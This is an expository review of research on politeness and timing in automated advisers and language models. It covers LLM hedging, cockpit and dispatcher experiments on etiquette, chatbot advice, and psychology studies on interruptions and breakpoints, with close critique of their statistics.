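Language models learn politeness from human text and later training, so a designer doesn't need to assign points to "please". *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) examines whether models use politeness in the same situations as people. In the study's scenarios, someone gives feedback on a performance or a piece of work, such as a piano recital or a batch of cookies, whose true quality is rated from zero to three hearts. The speaker wants to be informative, kind, or both, or has no stated goal.

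When the models had to choose from a fixed set of phrases, the larger ones often chose as people did. People asked to be both kind and informative about a terrible performance tend to say it "wasn't terrible", and the best-fitting open model did too. The match was worse when the goal was only to inform. People often said that a poor performance was bad, while the models sometimes still softened the verdict.

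Zhao and Hawkins then had 156 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) write their own feedback, and classified the strategies in it. Both people and models used more positive politeness as the work got better. People also used less negative politeness, such as hedges and indirect phrasing, when they had something good to say, while the models kept using a lot of it. The overall difference between people's and models' mix of strategies was statistically reliable but small. Newer models may behave differently.

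In Miller's model, hedged praise has more redress than it needs, because praise carries little threat. The reader may assume a threat to explain the excess. Zhao and Hawkins give the example of a system that calls an analysis "reasonably sound". The user cannot tell whether the analysis has weaknesses or this is just how the system expresses full approval. A user who takes the hedge at face value may spend an afternoon looking for a fault that isn't there. But learning to ignore the system's hedges could mean missing a real warning.

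A separate group of 156 people compared human and model replies and preferred the model's in 66% of trials. Zhao and Hawkins could not explain why, because the preferred and rejected replies used nearly the same mix of politeness strategies. They suspect that the judges, who were rating feedback on someone else's work, may have picked whichever reply sounded nicer and overlooked how good the work was supposed to be. Someone who wanted to know whether their own work was sound might choose differently.

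Zhao and Hawkins also suggest that users may want an AI system to keep its distance. Mott's participants preferred the robot's negative politeness, but the two studies use the term for different kinds of wording. The robot apologised, cited a rule and refused clearly. Much of the negative politeness that Zhao and Hawkins found in the models consists of hedges, which leave the reader unsure of the verdict. The robot experiment supports creating distance through formality, but not through vagueness.

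## Experiments on polite and rude automated advice

People can rate a reply as tactful and still ignore it, so to find out whether a machine's manners change what people do, researchers have to give them a task and an adviser and record the results. Parasuraman and Miller did this in a simulator experiment on engine faults, reported in 2004, which they believed provided the first evidence that etiquette matters in a simulated safety-critical system. They varied the timing of the adviser's messages, which contained no apologies or hedges of the kind that Brown and Levinson catalogued.

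### The patient adviser and the impatient one

Sixteen people, some of them light-aircraft pilots and the rest non-pilots, worked on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a flight simulation common in automation research. They steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, which kept them about as busy as the operator of a real system. An automated adviser helped them with a third task, monitoring the engines and diagnosing faults. It displayed short messages with a reading that was close to its limit, another reading to check, and a possible cause.

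The patient version of the adviser gave five seconds' warning before each piece of advice. It stayed silent if the user was already making the check it was about to recommend, and it waited for the user to finish one check before proposing the next. The impatient version gave no warning, told users to make checks they were already making, and urged the next check before they had finished the current one. Parasuraman and Miller tested each style at two levels of reliability, with correct advice for either 60% or 80% of malfunctions.

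People diagnosed more faults correctly with the more reliable adviser, and they trusted it more. The patient style also improved both diagnosis and trust, at either level of reliability. In interviews afterwards, people complained that the impatient adviser interrupted them during a diagnosis, and few complained about the patient one.

These results cover trust and performance but don't include a separate count of how often people followed the advice, so the suggestion that manners changed people's use of the adviser is an inference from how well they did. Trust ratings rose when the adviser's manners improved and its reliability stayed the same, which could mean that patience corrected an unfair distrust or that it made people trust the adviser more than they should have. Their better diagnoses suggest the first explanation, but people can also diagnose better simply because nobody is interrupting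 them.

Parasuraman and Miller ran a control group of four people to test whether interruption alone had caused the harm in the main experiment. This group received general reminders that flying matters but that they should not forget the engines. In one condition, the reminders came with a warning, or not at all if the person was busy with a diagnosis. In the other, they came at any moment. Reliability still affected diagnosis and trust in this group, but intrusiveness had no significant effect on either. Parasuraman and Miller concluded that interruption alone had not caused the harm. They thought the cause was nagging, because a machine that tells people to do what they are already doing seems to be telling them to hurry up.

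Four people are too few to support that conclusion. A group that small would miss all but a very large effect, and finding a significant result in sixteen people but not in four doesn't show that the two effects differ. Parasuraman and Miller also suggested that people found the general reminders easier to ignore. That may well be right, but it explains the result by attention rather than rudeness. People can skip a platitude about flying, but they have to read a specific instruction about an engine reading and compare it with what they are doing.

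### Whether good manners make up for low reliability

In the experiment's best-known result, people made diagnoses almost as well with a patient adviser that was 60% reliable as with an impatient one that was 80% reliable. The difference was not statistically significant, and Parasuraman and Miller took this as support for the "intriguing notion" that good etiquette can compensate for low reliability.

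A non-significant difference means that the data can't rule out zero, but they may not rule out an important difference either, and with 16 people they rule out very little. If everyone worked in both conditions, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. If it compared two groups of eight, the difference would have had to be about twice as large for the same chance of detection. To show that two conditions are equivalent, researchers have to decide in advance how small a difference counts as negligible (three percentage points, say) and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

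The experiment supports the more modest conclusion that bad timing lowered performance at both levels of reliability, by enough to use up much of the benefit of a better adviser. An engineer who raises an adviser's accuracy from 60% to 80% could therefore lose much of the gain to bad timing. Improving accuracy is still worthwhile, because people performed best when the adviser was both reliable and patient. Parasuraman and Miller did not claim otherwise, and they called their results preliminary.

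Later writers have repeated the general claim less carefully. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) cites review findings that polite, socially competent systems gain more trust, satisfaction and acceptance, particularly in health care and education. *Agentic Large Language Models* likewise states that people trust machines more when they follow social etiquette, and that this improves performance as well as satisfaction. Neither statement matches the findings of the largest attempt to repeat the 2004 result.

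### Taxis and battlefields

In his master's thesis at Clemson University, *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, Guyton (2021) set out to repeat the finding with more people and a task that was new to them. He also wanted to know whether etiquette matters in everyday work, where mistakes have minor consequences. Guyton and Pak (2020) had described the plan in a conference paper with the same title, starting from the premise that good etiquette helps.

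Guyton had 208 undergraduates take part online from home and analysed data from 204 of them. About half played a taxi dispatcher. A map showed customers, taxis and some irrelevant buses, and players had ten seconds to match the closest taxi and customer. The others played a battlefield commander and matched friendly units with enemy ones. The games were otherwise nearly identical, so that any difference in results would come from how much seemed to be at stake.

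An automated assistant listed possible pairings and their distances. Each person played four blocks of 50 rounds, one for each combination of list order and reliability. The assistant listed the pairings in random order in two blocks and sorted them from best to worst in the other two. Its calculations were correct 80% or 60% of the time, the same levels as in 2004.

The experiment varied the etiquette of the message shown after each round. The polite version praised a correct answer ("great job, you matched the best pair, keep it up"), and after a wrong one it apologised and encouraged the player to try again. The rude version gave only a flat "correct answer" for a success and blamed the player for a failure, with messages such as "you are wrong, you cost the company the fare". The polite version also used green for success, while the rude one used red and exclamation marks for failure.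 In a pilot test, 13 people rated the polite messages as significantly more polite.

Guyton expected the polite group to do better. The averages came out as follows.

| Measure | Taxi, polite | Taxi, rude | Battlefield, polite | Battlefield, rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 64.3% | 68.9% | 65.6% | 65.3% |
| Response time (seconds) | 5.70 | 5.56 | 5.65 | 5.76 |
| Total trust (out of 400) | 225 | 224 | 222 | 222 |
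| Perceived workload (sum of six scales) | 364 | 376 | 338 | 362 |

Rude feedback went with better accuracy in the taxi game, by a little over two extra correct answers in a block of 50. In the battlefield game it made no difference to accuracy. It didn't change response times in either game. People who received it found the work more demanding on the whole, and Guyton attributes that effect to the battlefield game. (His text gives 376 for the rude battlefield group, where his table has 362.)

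Total trust hardly differed between the polite and rude groups. Guyton nevertheless counts his prediction about trust as partly confirmed, because the polite group scored higher on one of the four questions in the trust questionnaire, at 66.7 against 62.8 on a scale from 10 to 100. But that question asked how confident people were that they could do the task without the assistant, so a high score reflects self-confidence and, if anything, suggests that people felt less need of the assistant. On another question, about how much they actually used the assistant, the rude group scored higher when the list was sorted, at 59.8 against 53.

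Constant feedback may itself have obscured any difference between Guyton's two groups. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people received immediate feedback on their performance with an automated aid whose reliability changed from block to block. Their performance followed the changes in reliability, but their trust did not, and it fell in both of the study's groups. If feedback after every answer has this effect regardless of tone, Guyton's two groups were unlikely to differ in their trust scores.

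### Eight hundred blocks from two hundred people

A more serious problem with Guyton's statistics is that he seems to have treated the four blocks from each person as if four different people had played them. A test that compares the polite and rude groups should count each person once, because nobody saw both kinds of feedback. With 204 people, that leaves about 200 degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information available for estimating error. Guyton's main tests have 820, roughly the number of blocks played.

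This makes the results look more certain than they are. Someone who is quick at reading maps will do well in all four blocks, so each block after the first adds less information than a new person would. How much less depends on how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between people. A rough calculation from Guyton's figures suggests that the taxi result would stop being significant if that share were about a third.

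A third is a plausible share. Catlab, the Clemson lab that ran the study, has since examined how 398 undergraduates used an AI chatbot over 30 quiz questions. According to catlab's *lab news*, stable individual differences accounted for 41% of the variance in whether students consulted the chatbot and 48% in whether they simply took its answer. Those figures concern the choice to use an aid rather than accuracy on a map, but they show how much people can differ consistently on this sort of task.

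Other parts of Guyton's analysis are fragile too. One table lists 111 people in the polite condition, and another lists 107. He found that rude feedback also helped with a secondary task, which was to spot a particular name among others as they appeared. But this finding comes from only 48 people, because he removed the 156 who scored below 10% on that task. Removing people based on the outcome being measured can create or hide a difference between groups.

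The published version of the study, *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance*, makes the narrower claim that rude etiquette increased reliance on the assistant, and that this improved performance when the assistant was most capable, sorting the list with 80% reliability. Rude etiquette also raised workload and lowered people's self-confidence. The doubt about the thesis also applies to these results unless the published analysis counts each person once.

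If the published explanation is right, the rude group was more accurate because shaken players relied more on the assistant. That reliance helps when the assistant is better than the player, but would lower accuracy when it is worse. In the thesis, the rude group averaged 73.6% with the sorted list and the polite group 71.1%. Both were only slightly above the roughly 70% a player would have scored by always taking the top pairing, which was right about 80% of the time in the reliable blocks and 60% in the others. The authors describe part of the effect as "automation bias", the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

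Guyton offers several other explanations. The rude messages were shorter and got to the point sooner. People in the rude condition rated the task as more important, which may have made them try harder, and some may have wanted to beat a machine that insulted them. The red lettering may also have caught their attention before they read the text. He can't separate these explanations because tone, length, colour and punctuation all changed together. Testing the polite text in red would be an easy first step towards separating them.

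He also suggests that neutral or slightly rude feedback could help train overconfident new users. The evidence for this is thin. It consists of a four-point difference in self-confidence, a questionable significance test and a likely increase in workload.

### Why the two experiments can both be right

The two experiments changed different things, so the larger one's result does not override the smaller one's. The messages from Parasuraman and Miller's impatient adviser came at bad moments and repeated what people already knew, but their wording was as neutral as the patient adviser's. Guyton's assistant presented its list the same way to everyone. Its rude messages came after the player had answered, too late to affect that answer, and judged the player's work without offering advice.

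A machine could therefore do harm by interrupting but not by being curt, and a curt message could even help if it is shorter. The results are also compatible with Miller's definition of etiquette, because in a cockpit it is bad manners to interrupt a busy colleague but not to speak plainly. They are less compatible with the claim that polite machines get better performance, since that requires wording and timing to work in the same way.

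A badly timed message also mattered more in the simulator, where it competed with flying and participants had two other tasks to manage by hand. Guyton gave his players a second task too, but most of them largely ignored it. He had listed the lack of a workload measure as a gap in the 2004 experiment, and his own data do little to fill it.

Feedback from automated tutors is more like Guyton's messages than like advice in a cockpit, and the reported results for tutors favour good etiquette. Guyton describes work by Yang and Dorneich (2018) in which well-chosen etiquette in a tutoring system improved students' motivation, confidence, satisfaction and performance. Yang and Dorneich also stressed the need to prevent bad interactions, which can arise when designers don't consider tone and a neutral message comes across as a rebuff.

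One reason for the difference may be that a student stuck on a hard problem can get discouraged and stop trying. Guyton's undergraduates earned course credit for completing 200 short rounds, and a ten-second matching game gives little opportunity to get discouraged. If so, courtesy would matter most where people are free to leave, and an experiment that rewards them for staying would miss much of courtesy's benefit. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

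### Requests from colleagues

In two experiments from 2010, with 19 and 20 participants, Miller and his colleagues tested whether polite wording makes people more likely to comply with requests. Participants played dispatchers and received requests that supposedly came from other people. Politeness affected compliance when the researchers varied how familiar the requester was, but not when they varied the requester's rank.

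This result is consistent with the trouble Miller's model had with power. People may comply with a senior colleague whether or not the request is polite. But each experiment had only about twenty people, so the researchers could easily have missed a real effect of politeness in the experiment on rank.

In a later experiment, college students and combat air controllers, the military specialists who direct aircraft from the ground, worked through a simulated team task in which someone gave them instructions. The researchers varied how polite the instructions were and how close the person giving them was to the recipient, in team membership and affinity. According to the summary in SAGE Podcast's *Politeness in Teams*, both groups thought better of people who were more polite and of people who were closer to them. Closeness also affected how polite an identical request seemed, as the distance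 term in the face-threat formula predicts.

Politeness made the students more likely to comply but the controllers less likely, even though it improved the controllers' opinion of the speaker. An experimenter who had only asked how people felt about the speaker would have wrongly predicted that politeness would make the controllers comply more.

The controllers' training is a plausible explanation. In their work, orders come in short set phrases, and a request full of courtesies may sound optional or not very urgent. Under Miller's theory, the excess redress would be a breach of etiquette for that job. Alternatively, the experts may have felt freer to use their own judgement when an order was phrased as a request. Either way, a designer who tests an alert on students could choose a wording that trained crews are slower to obey.

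In all three experiments, the requests came from people, or from what participants believed were people. The experiments test the theory that Miller wants to apply to machines, but not whether it holds for machines. Lumer and Buschmeier's participants saw robots as more distant than people in the same jobs, so even the effect of familiarity might be weaker when a machine makes the request.

### How much a polite word does between people

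Results for ordinary requests between people suggest that polite wording in automated advice may have only a small effect. *Please and no, thank you* (2022) reports 12 experiments on politeness and compliance. Adding a polite word to a request raised compliance by a Cohen's $d$ (the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation) of 0.11, which was not statistically significant. An effect of that size would make the average person who heard "please" more compliant than about 54% of those who didn't, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

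An effect this small is also very hard to detect. An experiment comparing two separate groups would need about 1,300 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Guyton's study, which was large for this field, had about 100 in each etiquette condition. A null result for "please" from an experiment of that size is therefore nearly uninformative, and a large positive result should be viewed with some suspicion.

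Other parts of the same research found bigger effects. People who received a polite request complied more than they wanted to ($d = 0.95$). They also declined more readily when they could answer "No, thank you" than when their only option was a bare "No" ($d = 0.34$). A polite "yes" made no such difference. The paper concludes that the lack of a polite way to refuse may explain compliance better than the charm of the request does.

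In automated systems, the wording of the reply buttons may matter as well as the wording of the message. A reminder to install an update might offer "Yes" and "No", or "Yes" and "Not today, thanks". If people feel awkward about refusing a machine, the second version should make refusing easier and so reduce compliance. A firm would then prefer the first version if it wanted more installations, and the second if it wanted users to make the choice they really favoured. It is unclear whether people feel this awkwardness towards a dialogue box, since the evidence that they are polite to computers at all is mixed.

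### Advice from chatbots

Pak, who chaired Guyton's thesis committee, also worked with Rovira and McLaughlin to test whether polite advice from a chatbot would make people more gullible. According to catlab's summary, people took a difficult quiz with help from either a polite chatbot or a neutral one. Both chatbots sometimes hallucinated, giving wrong answers that sounded plausible.

Pak and colleagues analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell good advice from bad from their general willingness to accept advice. Let $H$ be the share of correct answers that someone accepts and $F$ the share of wrong answers that they accept. Sensitivity is then

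$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Suppose that a user accepts 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.5. If she becomes more suspicious of everything and accepts only 80% and 25%, she will fall for fewer hallucinations, but her $d'$ is still about 1.5, because she has paid for the improvement by rejecting more good answers. Her sensitivity rises only if she gets better at telling the two apart.

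People who used the polite chatbot had modestly higher sensitivity to hallucinations and a more conservative response bias. Pak and colleagues suggest that politeness could help users evaluate advice critically. They acknowledge that the effects were small but argue that such improvements could add up over millions of conversations.

This result runs against the common fear that a polite machine makes people too ready to believe it. It fits the published study of taxis and battlefields, in which rude feedback made people rely more on the assistant and doubt themselves. Perhaps politeness leaves people confident enough to disagree, or a courteous answer sounds less authoritative than a flat one. But both results come from the same laboratory, and one study compared polite wording with neutral wording while the other compared it with blame. A replication by another group, using rude, neutral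 and polite versions of equal length, would be more useful than either explanation.

Much of the recent work on chatbot advice varies the content of the advice but not its politeness. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people AI advice across 30 kinds of decision and varied how much the AI agreed with them. On average, the advice moved people away from their initial leanings, and a more agreeable AI moved them less. Participants did not prefer the more agreeable version. Because a chatbot can disagree politely or agree rudely, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of politeness.

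*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), an experiment with a final sample of 572 people, also found that people did not necessarily follow the advice they liked. Those who had a decision to make entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the money they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers told everyone truthfully whether they were talking to a person or a machine. People preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither kind changed how much they chose to give. The researchers did not vary the wording of the advice, so the experiment does not show whether wording matters, but its result is a reason to measure decisions directly rather than infer them from which adviser people prefer.

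Researchers who vary a chatbot's politeness first need to check that its polite replies suit the users' culture. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a test of taarof, the Persian custom of ritual offers and refusals, in which 84.5% of a model's replies counted as polite on a standard measure but only 41.7% were culturally appropriate. Researchers who relied on that measure in an experiment with Iranian users could easily include inappropriate replies in the polite condition and then wrongly attribute the results to politeness.

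The classic effects of automation on human performance were found in trained operators working in narrow domains. In a 2026 commentary, also summarised by catlab, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin consider it an open question whether those effects will persist, intensify or change now that nearly a billion mostly untrained people use chatbots for tasks of every kind. The students and the air controllers reacted in opposite ways, which suggests that training can reverse at least the effects of etiquette.

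## What an interruption costs the person interrupted

The patient engine adviser combined advance warning with good timing. Psychologists who study interruption have tested the two separately. They mostly measure how long people take to get back to work and how many mistakes they then make, and seldom ask whether the interruption is rude.

*Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (Trafton, Altmann and colleagues, 2003) divides an interruption into stages. Suppose a bookkeeper is entering an invoice when a message from the payroll system flashes on her screen.

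| Stage | Definition | The bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A signal that another task is waiting | The message flashes |
| Interruption lag | The time from the alert to the start of the other task | She types the last digits of the amount |
| Secondary task | The task that interrupts, however important it is | She corrects an employee's hours |
| Resumption lag | The time from the end of the secondary task to the first action on the original one | She looks for her place on the invoice |
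| Return to work | The first action on the original task | She types the tax code |

If the payroll screen simply replaced the invoice, the interruption lag would be zero. The bookkeeper would have needed a moment to think of the tax code even without the interruption, so only part of the resumption lag is lost time. Researchers therefore subtract the normal gap between two actions from the resumption lag to find the time lost.

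### How a suspended goal fades

Most of this research tests a model called memory for goals, which Altmann and Trafton (2002) developed as a computer simulation of how people solve the Tower of Hanoi. People solving this puzzle often have to set one goal aside while they work out another. In the model, a goal is any intention to act, such as "enter the tax code next". Each goal has a level of activation, which determines how easily it comes to mind, and the person acts on the most active goal.

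Activation depends partly on how much the person has used the goal:

$$A = \ln\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of times she has retrieved the goal and $T$ is the time in seconds since she formed it. Thinking about the goal raises $n$, and time spent on anything else raises only $T$. This simple form suits intervals of up to a few tens of seconds.

Trafton and Altmann estimate that one mental cycle takes about a tenth of a second, so the bookkeeper could retrieve her goal ten times in one second of concentration, giving it an activation of 2.3. If she then stops thinking about it while she deals with payroll, its activation falls quickly at first and then more slowly, to 1.6 after 3 seconds away, 1.0 after 13 seconds and 0.7 after 23 seconds. If she had enough warning to concentrate for two seconds instead of one, the goal would be about as active after 13 seconds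 away as it would otherwise be after 3.

The other source of activation is cues. A half-completed invoice on the screen adds activation to any goal the bookkeeper has linked to it. In the model, she needs such a cue to return to the invoice, because the payroll goal is more recent and would otherwise keep directing what she does. She has to form the link before she leaves the invoice, and the cue has to be there when she comes back.

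The model therefore predicts that a second or two of warning helps, and that longer interruptions are more disruptive, though each extra second matters less than the one before. Demanding interruptions should also be more disruptive, because they leave people no chance to rehearse what they were doing.

### Eight seconds' warning

Trafton and colleagues tested the effect of warning on 17 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory. They planned tank missions in a simulation, choosing vehicles, fuel and munitions. Over three 20-minute sessions, the computer switched them 30 times to a radar-like display, where they spent about 30 seconds classifying approaching objects as hostile or neutral. Eight people got eight seconds' warning from a flashing window with a pair of eyes in it. The keyboard and mouse froze during the warning. The other nine got no warning. Everyone talked aloud as they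 worked, so the researchers could hear whether they prepared.

People who got a warning prepared for an average of 13.5 of the 30 interruptions, compared with 3.1 for people who didn't, although nobody had told them that preparing might help. In 62% of their preparatory remarks, people rehearsed what they would do next rather than what they had just been doing. In 79%, they referred to something visible on the screen, which fits the model's emphasis on cues.

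In the first session, the warning shortened the resumption lag by about four seconds. The difference was no longer reliable in later sessions because the people without a warning had learned to resume faster. With eight or nine people in each group, a modest benefit could still have gone undetected.

Even in the first session, people lost eight seconds of work to the warning and saved only four. Trafton and colleagues expect a warning of one or two seconds to work as well, based on the model, but the experiment tested only eight seconds and none. They also made resumption harder on purpose. After each interruption, the software moved the cursor to a corner and deselected every window so that people couldn't use either to mark their place. A warning may help less in ordinary software that leaves the cursor where it was.

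### Length and difficulty

In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008), students programmed a simulated video recorder, a task with many small steps. Every few seconds the recorder vanished and they had to follow a moving aeroplane symbol with the mouse. Twelve students took an average of 1.55 seconds to click again after an interruption, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks on trials without interruptions.

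A further experiment, with usable data from 11 students, varied the length of the interruption from 3 to 58 seconds. On the fitted curve, the resumption lag is about 1.2 seconds after a 3-second interruption, 1.5 seconds after 13 seconds and 1.8 seconds after 58. This helps explain why Gillie and Broadbent, in a well-known 1989 study, saw no harm from interruptions of either 30 seconds or nearly three minutes. Both lengths fall where the curve rises slowly, and they measured performance on the whole task, which can hide a delay of a second.

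Monk and colleagues conclude that the curve starts to level off between 13 and 23 seconds, but the logarithm they fitted never levels off, and 11 people are too few to tell a slow rise from none. They suggest that people who alternate between tasks should switch at least every 15 seconds. On their curve, switching more often makes each return quicker but increases the total delay. One interruption of a minute adds about 0.9 seconds to the normal gap between clicks, while four interruptions of 15 seconds add about 2.4 seconds in all.

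A third experiment, with 36 students, varied what the students did during the interruption. The resumption lag averaged 1.32 seconds after a blank screen and 1.61 seconds after following the aeroplane. It rose to 1.79 seconds when students had to listen to letters and judge whether each came before or after the previous one in the alphabet. The letter task also raised the share of wrong first moves to 6%, from 1% or 2% in the other groups. Each extra second of the letter task added about 39 milliseconds to the lag, compared with 11 for the blank screen.

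Rehearsal is a reasonable explanation, since people are free to think about the recorder while the screen is blank but not during the letter task. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) also found that people took longer to resume a puzzle after longer interruptions and more complex ones. People should therefore take longer to resume work after a pop-up with a hard question than after a progress bar that covers the screen for just as long.

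### Losing one's place

The video recorder's display gave students some help, because the selected buttons and the cursor showed how far they had got. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, used a task in which nothing on the screen showed which step came next. Three hundred students repeated a cycle of seven steps whose initials spell UNRAVEL. Each step required a simple choice about the characters on the screen, such as whether one was underlined or italic (U) or whether one was red or yellow (R). Every six steps or so, the students had to copy a few characters and then pick up where they had left off.

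Students were interrupted to copy four characters, which took 4.4 seconds on average. On the next step, they went to the wrong place in the sequence 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% on later steps. When they copied only two characters, which took 2.8 seconds, the rate was still 4.3% on the next step, compared with 2.0% on later steps. The interruptions did not increase other mistakes, such as calling a red character yellow, and their effect on sequence errors was gone after one step.

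Decay can't be the whole explanation, because the shorter interruption lasted no longer than an ordinary step of the task. Altmann and colleagues suggest that attending to one step keeps the related steps active, and that turning to something else stops this. Their result supports the model's account of cues more than its account of time.

After the four-character interruptions, people were more likely to repeat the step they had just done than to skip one, whereas in uninterrupted work they were more likely to skip one. Repeating a step does little harm on a computer form that rejects duplicates, but it could be dangerous if the step is giving a patient a drug.

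The longer interruptions added only 0.3 seconds to these students' next response, and the shorter ones had no reliable effect on speed. Most earlier studies had found the reverse, a clear delay and no extra errors. Altmann and colleagues point out that many of those studies used richer displays, which may have let people take time to work out where they were in the task. A display that marks completed steps may therefore replace some mistakes with short delays. A designer who recorded only speed in the UNRAVEL task would have concluded that a three-second interruption did no harm.

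### Breakpoints

The interruptions described so far came at more or less arbitrary moments. The model suggests that interruptions should be less disruptive when someone has just finished a piece of work and has little to keep in mind. A breakpoint is the boundary between two such pieces. *Oasis* (2010), a framework for deciding when to deliver notifications, traces the idea of breakpoints to psychology experiments in which people divided an activity they were watching into units. Different observers tend to divide the same activity in similar ways.

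Breakpoints can be fine, medium or coarse. For someone writing a report, finishing a paragraph might be a fine breakpoint, switching to another document a medium one, and switching from writing to another activity a coarse one. The writer has less to remember at a coarse breakpoint, but may not reach one for an hour.

Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, asked 25 people to watch recordings of three computer tasks: correcting a document, summarising a video clip and searching the web for a publication. The viewers noted coarse breakpoints on the first viewing and fine ones on the second, and agreement ranged from 60% to 80%. Adamczyk and Bailey predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be the breakpoints that many viewers had noted, and that the worst would be in the middle of actions that viewers had divided up differently. A designer may not need viewers if a job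 has a written procedure. Powers and Scerbo (2023), in *Examining the Effect of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies*, identified coarse and fine breakpoints by hierarchical task analysis, which divides a job into goals and subgoals.

Sixteen students then did the tasks themselves. An experimenter watched their screens from another computer and sent a full-screen news item at a best, worst or random moment, or not at all. The students had to choose a headline for the item before they could go on. Interruptions at the best moments annoyed them 56% less than those at the worst moments and 43% less than those at random moments.

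The students also rated the program 43% more respectful of their task when it interrupted at the best moments than at the worst. It sent the same kind of news item in both cases, so timing alone made the difference. Their ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly. In the video task, the worst moment came during the clip, when a full-screen message would also hide the picture, so some of the annoyance there may have had little to do with mental effort.

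This experiment compared clear boundaries with the middle of an action, not coarse breakpoints with fine ones. Iqbal and Bailey (2007) tried to detect all three sizes of breakpoint automatically in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*. Their statistical models found breakpoints reasonably well but were worse than expected at distinguishing their sizes. People were less frustrated and reacted faster when notifications waited for a breakpoint than when they arrived immediately. *Oasis* reports that waiting also shortens the resumption lag. It is therefore easier for software to hold a notification until any breakpoint than to choose a coarse breakpoint over a fine one.

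### Faster work and more stress

*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) found that people took less time over their work when they were interrupted often. Forty-eight people, most of them German university students, played a human resources manager with a backlog of emails after a holiday. Each person answered three sets of 12 emails. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes with a question, either about staff matters or about something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for the company party.

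| Average | No interruptions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress (scale of 1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (scale of 1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

The times leave out the time people spent answering the supervisor. At one question every two minutes, a 20-minute set would contain about ten questions. If each took more than about 15 seconds to answer, people would still have finished later than they would have without interruptions. Part of the saving also came from writing less. If time had been proportional to the number of words, shorter emails would account for about two-thirds of the saving with same-topic questions and a little under half with questions on other topics.

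Mark and colleagues suggest that people who expect to lose time to interruptions work faster to compensate, which causes them more stress, frustration and effort. This is compatible with a resumption lag after every interruption. Ten delays of three seconds add up to half a minute, which someone can easily recover over 20 minutes. Mark and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to measure working speed directly after each interruption to confirm their explanation.

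In Monk's video recorder experiment, students were slow to make the first click after each interruption, but their other clicks on those trials came only 0.51 seconds apart, compared with 0.95 seconds on trials without interruptions. They may have been hurrying, and they may also have planned several clicks ahead while they followed the aeroplane, since a card with the programme details stayed beside the screen.

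The topic of the supervisor's questions did not reliably affect time, errors or stress. The effects of similarity are harder to predict from the memory model than the effects of length. Fluegel (2020), who had students copy values from patient charts into a database, interprets the model as predicting that people resume faster after an interruption relevant to the task, because it helps them rehearse what they were doing. But similar material can also interfere. Gillie and Broadbent found interruptions more disruptive when they required the same kind of mental processing as the main task. In the UNRAVEL experiment, copying letters that were also answers in the main task did no more harm than copying digits.

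Other researchers have contradicted both halves of Mark's result. According to its full title, the 2010 working paper *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* found no effect on stress, pressure or flow. The Association for Psychological Science's *Even Small Distractions Derail Productivity* describes research at George Mason University in which interruptions lowered the overall quality of people's work. Mark and colleagues counted slips such as typing errors and misspelled names, and scored politeness by greetings and words like "please", so an email could do well on both measures and still be a poor answer.

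### Nurses, pilots and the missing parts of real work

Most of these participants were students doing unfamiliar tasks. Altmann and colleagues cite one study of trained staff, in which Grundgeiger and colleagues (2010) observed intensive care nurses, and list it among studies in which interruptions slowed people's return to work but did not increase errors. The result fits their suggestion that people use their surroundings to work out where they were, since a ward is full of cues such as a half-completed chart or a syringe on a tray.

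Monk and colleagues cite accident reports from 1969 and 1988 that partly attributed crashes to interruptions of the crew's pre-take-off checks. Pilots learn the order of the checks in training, but they still have to remember which ones they have already done that day. The UNRAVEL task separates knowing the order from knowing one's place in it, because participants lost their place even though they could all spell the word.

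An interrupted pilot may also never return to the checklist. In the laboratory, the original task reappears on the screen when the interruption ends, so people can be slow to resume it but can hardly forget it. Never resuming a task may be the most serious effect of an interruption, but average resumption lag includes only tasks that were resumed.

Participants in most of these experiments also had to deal with the interruption immediately. Trafton and colleagues cite office studies in which people tended to reach a logical stopping point first. People who can do that choose their own breakpoint, so the experiments may overstate the harm from an ordinary message that can wait.

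The people interrupted had almost no use for the news headlines or the aeroplane symbol, so any delay counted as a loss. A collision alert may make a pilot lose her place in a checklist, but it would be useless if it were held until she finished.

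## How a system can choose when to interrupt

A pilot needs a collision alert at once, but most messages can wait a little, so someone or something has to choose when to deliver them. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, distinguished four ways to make that choice. He gave the example of an operator who steers an unmanned aircraft while eight software agents look for information that could affect its mission. Under the immediate method, an agent that finds something makes the operator stop steering and deal with it. Under the negotiated method, the agent announces that it has something, and the operator decides whether and when to look. Under the mediated method, another program decides when the agents may interrupt. Under the scheduled method, they may interrupt only at set times, such as every 15 minutes.

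The patient engine adviser, which gave five seconds' warning, was mostly a mediated design because the software judged when the user was ready for more advice.

### Diplomats and coloured shapes

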